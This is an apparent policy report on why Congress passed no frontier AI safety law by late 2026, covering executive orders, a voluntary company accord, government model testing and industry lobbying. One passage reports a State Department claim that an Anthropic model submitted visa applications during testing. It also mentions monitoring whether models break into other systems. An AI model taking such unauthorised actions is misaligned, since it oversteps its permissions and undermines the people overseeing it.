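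Congress has sometimes given new committees more power. In 1977 Speaker Tip O'Neill gave five House committees a deadline to finish their parts of President Carter's energy plan, then had a special committee combine the results. This arrangement helped the House pass the plan in under four months. The Senate split the plan into several bills, and the final laws took until late 1978, largely because members still disagreed about natural gas prices.

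The Senate Intelligence Committee is formally a select committee, but it has been able to report bills since 1976. It reserves seats for members of four other committees whose work overlaps with its own, which makes its authority easier for them to accept. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a precedent for a powerful joint committee. From 1946 to 1977 it could report bills to both chambers. It built up considerable expertise, but critics thought it had become too close to the nuclear program it was meant to oversee. An AI committee with similarly concentrated power would risk becoming too close to AI developers.

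None of the senators' published descriptions clearly gives the new committee power to report bills. Gallego asks for recommendations, and Hickenlooper would leave the other committees in place. In late November Gallego was still presenting a single select committee as a way to speed up technology legislation, according to Focal News' *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). Without the power to report bills, the new committee could investigate companies and publicize dangers, but a bill would still need the support of a standing committee's chair, or of a party leader willing to bypass that standing committee.

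Those chairs will change in January 2027 anyway. Faisal expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey to take over Energy and Commerce. Pallone and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on Science, are ex officio co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). They have therefore had a year to work out how their committees might divide a bill. But their commission rejected the June draft over its substance, so Obernolte and Trahan can't assume that a new chair will want their version.

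## The White House under Biden and Trump

The committee chairs and party leaders who decided whether to advance a frontier AI bill also had to consider what the president wanted. Joe Biden favored safety rules for AI developers and Donald Trump mostly opposed them, but Congress passed no frontier AI safety law under either president.

### Influence before a bill reaches the president

No frontier AI bill has reached a president's desk, so any presidential influence came earlier, and there are three ways to exert it.

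One way a president can influence a bill before it passes is to threaten a veto. The White House budget office does this formally in a Statement of Administration Policy, usually issued when a bill is about to reach the floor, which says that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. A speech or social media post can have the same effect. Once members believe the threat, the bill's supporters must either change it or find enough votes to override a veto. Leaders never scheduled a frontier AI bill for a vote, so we can infer little from the lack of a formal threat.

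Presidents also influence the priorities of their own party's leaders in Congress. A Speaker or majority leader rarely gives floor time to a bill the president dislikes, and often finds time for one the president requests. In 2023 and 2024 Biden had this influence in the Senate but not in the Republican House. Trump has had it in both chambers since 2025.

A president can act without Congress by signing an executive order or persuading companies to make promises. An order binds federal agencies, but it can bind companies only where an existing statute gives the president authority over them. Such action can make a law seem less urgent, because the government already appears to be dealing with the problem. It can also help a bill by giving Congress a working program to make permanent.

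### Biden's pledges and executive order

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside testers. They also promised to share information about risks and protect their models from theft. The government had no way to punish a company that broke these promises. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to a fact sheet in which the White House (2024) called the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation."

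On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Most of it directed federal agencies, but section 4.2 required companies training or planning to train very large models to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the finished model and how they secured it, and the results of safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industries important to national defense.

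The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company using 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 145 days to cross that threshold. No model released by then was known to have crossed it, so the rule was aimed at the next generation.

A statute with the same rule would have been a frontier AI safety law, though a mild one, because the rule required companies to report test results but did not let the government act on bad ones. An executive order is much easier to undo than a statute. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it did not finish it before Biden left office.

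When Biden signed the order, he said Congress still needed to act, and in his 2024 State of the Union address he asked for a ban on AI voice impersonation and for a privacy law. The first request was general, and the other two were not about frontier safety. The administration does not appear to have sent Congress a draft frontier safety bill or campaigned for an existing proposal, such as the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing outline. An order was also far quicker than passing a law through a Republican House. Biden signed his more than six months before Chuck Schumer's group published its roadmap.

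### Trump's repeal and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The law firm Linklaters took this as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. The revocation ended the companies' duty to report on large training runs, and no statute replaced that duty. Three days later Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

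The Trump administration set out its AI policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, which described American dominance in AI as a national security imperative. Trump signed three more executive orders to accompany it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, these required agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first, sped up data center construction and promoted exports of American AI.

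The plan kept some of the government's safety work. It assigned CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks with developers, and it supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The House Science Committee (2026) noted in a hearing charter that many of the plan's policies matched the 89 recommendations of an earlier House report on AI, including one on advancing AI evaluations. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who later sponsored rival frontier bills, had led the group that wrote the report. But the plan included no request for Congress to require companies to submit their models for testing.

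Trump wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, a goal he had pursued through his December 2025 order and his March 2026 legislative framework. The framework also opposed new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). That would seem to rule out the AI Safety Board in Mark Warner's bill.

### How the government tests models before release

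Government testing of unreleased models began under Biden and continued under Trump. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. By June 2026 CAISI also had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to an expert quoted by CPO Magazine. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons.

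On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second arrangement, mainly for cybersecurity. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) explain in *New AI Executive Order* that reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale had prompted the order. In late May the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to a signing ceremony, then called it off at the last moment. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the postponed draft nearly identical to the signed order. Linklaters thought the final version was friendlier to industry than earlier leaked drafts had suggested.

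The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the government's own computer defenses. Section 3 covers developers, and it gave agencies 60 days to set up the following steps:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
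3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The order describes this framework as voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance," meaning government permission before release. Congress could still create such a requirement, but the clause suggests fairly clearly that the president would dislike a bill that did so.

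Suppose a developer plans to give several banks early access to a model on November 1. Under the framework, it could give the government access on October 2, wait until October 31, or skip the process. If the government found something alarming, nothing in the order would let officials delay the release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory.

The agencies appear to have met the 60-day deadline. In the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) reports that the White House reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check which models it covers.

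### Trump's "hoax" posts and the Republican response

By September 2026, security incidents and warnings from AI companies had increased the pressure on Congress. Trump responded on social media, calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy." On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," which he said the country had. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

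Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position the next day. He said warnings that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated, and that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House.

Several Republican senators did not support this. Roll Call reported that Hawley was glad the administration was testing models informally but wanted Congress to "put a little more process around it and firm it up" so that the testing would continue. His argument is strong because the testing depends on the goodwill of the companies and the president, and a new president can quickly cancel a predecessor's AI policy, as Trump did in January 2025.

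Senator Thom Tillis, who was retiring and had less to fear from contradicting Trump, objected to the word "hoax." He wanted an industry effort that he compared to the Manhattan Project.

John Thune and Ted Cruz had more to lose, but they were still negotiating with Amy Klobuchar the day after Trump's post. The next day, John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his shutdown bill. Trump's opposition therefore did not stop senior Republicans from working publicly on binding rules. It may have made them less willing to give floor time to a bill he might veto, but no senator involved in the talks said that was why the talks stalled.

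### The accord and the SI Force

At the White House meeting on September 29, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had chosen the name "super intelligence," or SI, to replace "artificial intelligence" in official documents, and that day he asked Congress to write the new name into law.

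*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

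The accord created no legal duties, though its text says that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance also praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

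On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force's first action was to tell companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and fix it immediately. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Gold (2026) called the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies (*Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

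The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also planned a system for companies to give the government early warning of incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

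On December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines for the accord. By December 31 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work.

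The SI Force persuaded six companies to set themselves a deadline for audits, so it is a little misleading to say that it "required" them. A statute that made the same commitment compulsory would be a frontier AI safety law, even if it added nothing else. The FRONTIER Act would add quite a lot, as the table shows.

| | White House arrangements, December 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
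| Outside audit | Six companies hire an auditor by December 31, with no date for finishing an audit | Large developers pay for an independent audit every year |
| Incident reports | The task force has told companies to report | Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No new power | The Commerce Secretary can restrict or suspend it for 45 days, then for 90 |
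| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million under the emergency provisions |
| What could end it | A decision by the president or the companies | A new act of Congress or a court ruling |

### How much did White House opposition matter?

Biden supported AI safety rules, so White House opposition does not explain why Congress passed no frontier AI safety law in 2023 or 2024. He had already imposed one such rule by executive order, and he would very probably have signed a bill like those the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024. Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, never called a vote on those bills.

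Congress passed no frontier AI safety law under Biden either, so other obstacles were enough to stop a bill in those years. Trump's opposition may still have mattered later. Biden could not influence the House's agenda and did not make a frontier law one of his main demands, so his presidency does not show what a determined president could have achieved with a supportive Congress.

Bills made less progress in committee after Trump succeeded Biden. Three frontier-related bills cleared committees in 2024, but there is no confirmed markup of one in the next Congress. This suggests Trump's views may have mattered. However, Republicans also took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee. He had argued for light regulation long before then, so he might have held back the same bills under a different president.

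Preemption is a better test of how much a president can do, because Trump actively wanted it. Republican leaders pushed for it repeatedly and never made a comparable effort for a frontier safety bill, which suggests that a president's wishes considerably affect the agenda. They still could not get preemption through the Senate. A president who wanted a safety law would probably have got one to the Senate floor, but it would also have needed 60 votes.

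The case for Trump's influence is strongest in the House. Johnson could have passed a bill without Democrats, and in June he had welcomed Obernolte's framework. By September, however, he was repeating Trump's view that companies did not need new rules. He may have reached that view independently, but with a narrow majority he had little to gain from passing a bill that the president was publicly attacking.

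### Did executive action take the place of a law?

Congress remained interested in AI legislation after Biden's executive order of October 2023, which suggests that the order had not made a law seem unnecessary. Schumer's forums continued, and nine months after the order the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute. Biden's executive action created a program that Congress could build on, but also one that Republicans could oppose.

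If Biden's executive order had been a substitute for a law, demand for a law should have returned when Trump repealed the order and ended its federal reporting duty. Little happened for eight months, until Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. But Trump also opposed such rules, so any renewed demand would have met stronger resistance.

In 2026 voluntary testing did not discourage sponsors of legislation either. Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft two days after Trump signed the June order, and more bills followed in July. Hawley saw informal testing as a reason to legislate. Klobuchar and Cruz already disagreed over who should test the models before the September accord, so the accord did not cause the Senate talks to stall. Johnson had likewise said, two weeks before companies signed the accord, that they could police themselves.

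The accord probably mattered more to congressional leaders than to the bills' sponsors. It gave Republicans who did not want a vote an alternative to point to, and its later deadlines gave them a reason to wait. The first deadline falls on December 31, three days before the 119th Congress ends. By then the companies are only supposed to have hired their auditors, so members may have no completed audits when they decide whether the accord is an adequate substitute for a law.

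## Industry lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic, two signatories of the White House accord, were by then spending record sums on federal lobbying. Many critics of the AI industry think such spending explains why Congress passed no frontier AI safety law. If so, bills should have advanced once major companies split over rules or began to support them. The companies did split in 2025, and in September 2026 several of their chief executives called for a slowdown.

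### How money can stop a bill without a vote

A congressional aide who covers AI usually covers several other subjects too, and has little time to learn how to test a model. Lobbyists offer briefings, lists of objections and amendments ready to insert, so companies rarely need to buy votes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbying mostly gives legislators who already agree with a group the information and labor to do more toward their shared goals, and that it changes few minds.

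Campaign donors get to meet senior congressional officials more often than other constituents do. In a field experiment published in 2016 by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom were campaign donors. The researchers randomly chose which offices were told that the visitors were donors and which were told only that they were constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when their offices were told the visitors were donors. The experiment measured access but not whether the meetings changed anyone's position.

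AI companies also hire people congressional offices already know. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that one of its new lobbyists had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025 and another had been a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. Safety advocates have paid for access as well. Politico reported in 2023 that a network funded largely by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices.

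A company that wants to stop a bill may need to persuade only the committee chair who would schedule it. Hall and Frank Wayman found some support for this in *Buying Time* (1990), a study of three House committees. Among members sympathetic to a contributor's position, those who received more money worked harder on the bill in committee. Earlier studies had looked mainly at floor votes, where the effect of money was hard to find.

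The threat of election spending can influence members of Congress even when no money is spent for or against them. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and claimed credit for his defeat. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of the industry's leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear that they would be targeted next.

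The influence of lobbying is hard to observe. If a committee chair shelves a bill after meeting a company's lobbyists, the public can't tell whether the lobbyists persuaded the chair or the chair already disliked the bill.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted 158 organizations lobbying on AI in 2022, more than 450 in 2023 and about 650 in 2024. In 2025 Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That figure covers every AI issue, including copyright, government contracts and data centers.

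The frontier developers spent very little on lobbying at first. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in the last quarter of 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and $2.99 million in 2025, based on the sum of quarterly figures compiled by Ithildin, an anonymous database, and the company's own filing for the end of 2025. Anthropic registered its first in-house lobbyists in March 2024. It spent about $3.1 million in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and more than that in the first half of 2026.

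The older technology companies still spent much more. OpenSecrets put Meta's total at $19.3 million in 2023 and $24.4 million in 2024. The table shows lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars. The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the industry, and the second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

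| Company | January to March | April to June | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The six companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, as saying that companies "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives."

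Most of the growth in lobbying spending came from the newer companies. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times story, reported that OpenAI nearly doubled its spending in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Meta's spending was also fairly flat. It reported $5.8 million for the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

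*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, and about $37 million since the start of 2024. These figures are higher than Issue One's, perhaps because POGO added the income that outside lobbying firms reported to the companies' own totals. Those totals are supposed to include payments to such firms, so adding the two can count some of the money twice.

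The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI companies, also raised its lobbying budget in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Its founders spent far more on elections than the firm spent on lobbying.

### What one filing reveals

Federal law requires companies that lobby to file a report every quarter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is more detailed than most. Issue One puts the company's lobbying spending for that quarter at $1.97 million.

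The report names seven lobbyists and sorts their work into seven areas: computing, science, defense, health care, consumer safety, energy and labor. It lists contacts with institutions including both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. It also lists 12 numbered bills, up from three in the previous quarter. They include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act on export controls, a bill on military AI and several on jobs.

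Anthropic's filing lists none of the main frontier safety bills. The FRONTIER Act came three days after the filing, but the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill was pending all quarter, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Anthropic's lobbyists may well have discussed the testing bill and the draft, which would fall under the filing's broad entry for "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards." Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) listed AI safety standards among the company's main subjects that quarter.

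The filing omits most of what we would need to judge the lobbying's influence. It doesn't give Anthropic's position on any bill, so a company lobbying for the Chip Security Act and one lobbying against it could file identical reports. It doesn't name the members or aides the lobbyists met. It also doesn't divide the $1.97 million by subject, so we can't tell how much went to frontier safety. Nearly all of Anthropic's lobbying did concern AI, whereas Meta's total also covers privacy, content moderation and digital taxes, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much of it went to AI.

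A company can disclose even less, as OpenAI did in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025. The report lists $890,000 in lobbying expenses, four lobbyists, and subjects as broad as "artificial intelligence" and "cybersecurity," but it names no bills. OpenAI's earlier filings did name bills, including the Thune-Klobuchar bill of 2023, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

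Lobbying disclosure reports leave out advertising, grants to think tanks and donations to super PACs. They also leave out a chief executive's occasional meetings with senators, because the law requires people to register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client.

### The super PACs of 2026

The AI industry's largest election network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry. The network wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

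Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each to an AI super PAC network (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. In April 2026 the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). It has separate committees for Democratic and Republican candidates and a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the spending.

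Public First, which supported stronger safeguards, opposed it and received $40 million from Anthropic in two donations, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own political committees, mainly on elections for state office. That spending might discourage new state AI laws but could do little to influence Congress directly.

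AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. More than a quarter of that money went to one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. One safety advocate took its silence as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible for Bores's loss, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

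Even if the spending defeated Bores, it may have had little effect on what Congress does, because the candidate who beat him also supports AI safety. It could still have served as a warning to other candidates, since few can count on $15 million from a friendly super PAC.

Most voters who saw the advertisements would not have learned much about AI policy. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on one that called the candidate, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the nomination and presumably knew who had paid for the advertisement.

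In the general election the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a late October analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to competitive general election races. Spending on a candidate who is certain to win may earn the winner's gratitude, even though it can't change who sits in Congress. It also raises the super PAC's win rate, which makes its threats more believable. White found the same strategy in the crypto industry.

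The network's committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, the most they spent in any competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, although most of that money came from crypto. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

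Leading the Future was founded in August 2025, so it cannot be the reason the 2024 bills failed. It also does not seem to have deterred sponsors in 2026, when members of both parties introduced more frontier AI bills than ever before. If it deterred anyone, it must have been committee chairs and party leaders, who could avoid its opposition by not advancing those bills. The losses in November probably weakened the threat, but Congress had already let the pre-election deadline pass.

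### What the companies asked for

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman asked for strict rules before almost anyone in Congress had proposed them. In May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licenses. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. Microsoft endorsed licensing later that month, and the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, included it in their outline for AI legislation in September.

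The industry was never united behind the idea. An IBM executive at the same hearing wanted rules for particular uses of AI and opposed a new agency. Google also preferred to leave regulation to existing agencies. Meta, which gave away its model weights, worried about rules that would make such releases impossible. OpenAI's position was less strict in private than in public. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act.

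In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for preemption of state AI laws, combined with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. In May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous," which was nearly the reverse of his 2023 testimony. The new administration opposed regulation, which made licensing hopeless, and state legislatures had become a more immediate concern. Andreessen Horowitz had argued for years that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone.

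Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state laws. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called it too blunt in June 2025 and asked instead for a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. The company endorsed California's SB 53 that September. It made its first donation to Public First in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026).

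In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. This position was a much larger change for OpenAI than for Anthropic. It also put the industry's political spending at odds with some of its leaders' statements, because OpenAI's president was still one of the main donors to a network that had spent the year campaigning for light regulation.

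On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out what a law should contain:

- Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The government could block a training run that was too risky.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

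Most of Amodei's plan resembles the FRONTIER Act. The main addition is a waiting period, which is meant to address the possibility that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check them. Amodei did not ask for a general pause.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture," in which a regulated industry bends the rules to its own benefit. Some members of Congress had made a similar complaint about Anthropic in September. Earle quoted James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

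Sacks's suspicion is reasonable in general, because a rich company can handle a licensing system more easily than a new one can, and a rule that slows everybody down helps whoever is ahead. But it does not fit the main bills of 2026 well, because their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers and small companies are mostly exempt. Amodei's waiting period would also hold back the leading company most, since that company would have the strongest models to put to work. A better version of Sacks's objection is that Anthropic would have great influence over how regulators measured risk, because few people outside the leading companies know how to measure it.

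### Research on lobbying and policy

In 2009, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues published *Lobbying and Policy Change*, one of the largest studies of whether the side with more money wins. They drew 98 federal policy issues at random from lobbying reports, so the sample included obscure disputes as well as famous ones. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides on each issue and followed each issue for four years.

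Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues studied, but when it did, it usually changed substantially. The side with more money, whether in lobbying budgets or campaign contributions, won only about half the time. Having senior government officials as allies was a much better predictor of winning.

Money may still influence policy despite those results. The study argued that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, which the wealthy often won, so their advantage is hard to see when looking only at new proposals. Rich and poor groups also often worked on the same side. The study could cover only issues that somebody was already lobbying on.

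Frontier AI differs because there had been no earlier contests over safety rules to shape existing policy. Companies that opposed such rules already had the outcome they wanted. Baumgartner's findings suggest that they would probably have kept it for several years even without outspending anyone.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, including lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews provide a useful list of mechanisms, but they measured what experts believed, not how much effect the companies had. They also took place before the industry had any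 large super PACs.

Newer work has mostly tracked donations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, investors and executives had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors before the midterms. Campaign Legal Center argues that such spending influences which bills officeholders support. Its evidence covers who gave and what the donors wanted, so it can't show how members of Congress would have acted without the money.

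### When companies lost, and when they asked for rules

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws is the clearest case of companies failing to get what they wanted. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This result suggests that money does not reliably win votes, although Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium meant the industry was not completely united.

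Company support was not enough to pass a safety bill either. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to permanently authorize the US AI Safety Institute before the end of the year. Neither of the two bills that would have done so got a floor vote.

Many of the companies that lobbied Congress also lobbied in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which was considerably milder. This suggests that industry opposition can weaken a law without preventing one. A similar process in Congress should have produced a weak federal law, unless something else blocked it.

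Opposition from the leading developers was not the only obstacle to a law. The closest thing to a direct test came in the autumn of 2026. The heads of several leading developers had by then called for a slowdown, but the Senate talks still stalled and no committee marked up a frontier AI bill before the election.

The test is weaker than it looks because only a few weeks separated the executives' call from the October recess, and endorsing a slowdown is much easier than accepting a particular bill with fines and audits. Companies could publicly ask for federal rules while lobbying to soften every draft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 23 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter than in the second, but their filings do not show whether they were lobbying for or against rules.

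The industry also remained divided. Most of the election money came from people who wanted light rules, though Anthropic's $40 million was an exception. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Andreessen Horowitz had not joined the call for a slowdown, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in its accounts shortly before the election.

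### Why blocking is easier than passing

The strongest reply to the argument from the moratorium vote is that the vote tested whether companies could pass legislation. Lobbying and campaign money could explain Congress's inaction even if companies could only block bills.

An industry can block bills more easily than it can pass them, because a bill has to survive several decisions and can fail at any one. Suppose there are five, such as a chair's choice to schedule the bill, a committee vote, a vote in each chamber and the president's signature. If the industry had a separate 70 percent chance of getting its way on each, a bill it wanted would pass about 17 percent of the time (0.7^5), and a bill it opposed would pass about 0.2 percent of the time (0.3^5).

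Real decisions are not independent. A company that persuades one Republican chair is more likely to persuade the next, which narrows the gap between the two figures, but the gap is so large that the basic point still holds. The moratorium's defeat is consistent with the industry being able to stop almost any safety bill, even after some of its largest members had changed sides.

Bills in Congress are easy to block, which also helps opponents outside the industry. Unions, safety groups and Republican governors had much less lobbying money than the technology companies, yet they repeatedly helped defeat preemption. If a poorly funded coalition can help block a bill, doing so doesn't require $13 million in lobbying every half year. Industry money could still explain why no safety law passed, but it was less necessary than it would have been if bills were hard to block.

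No public record shows that a company asked Cruz to cancel his July markup or Speaker Mike Johnson to keep AI off the House floor. Cruz was arguing for light regulation before Leading the Future existed, and he objected to Mark Warner's bill after several leading developers had called for a slowdown. Lobbyists did not need to change his mind, though they may have given him arguments and encouragement.

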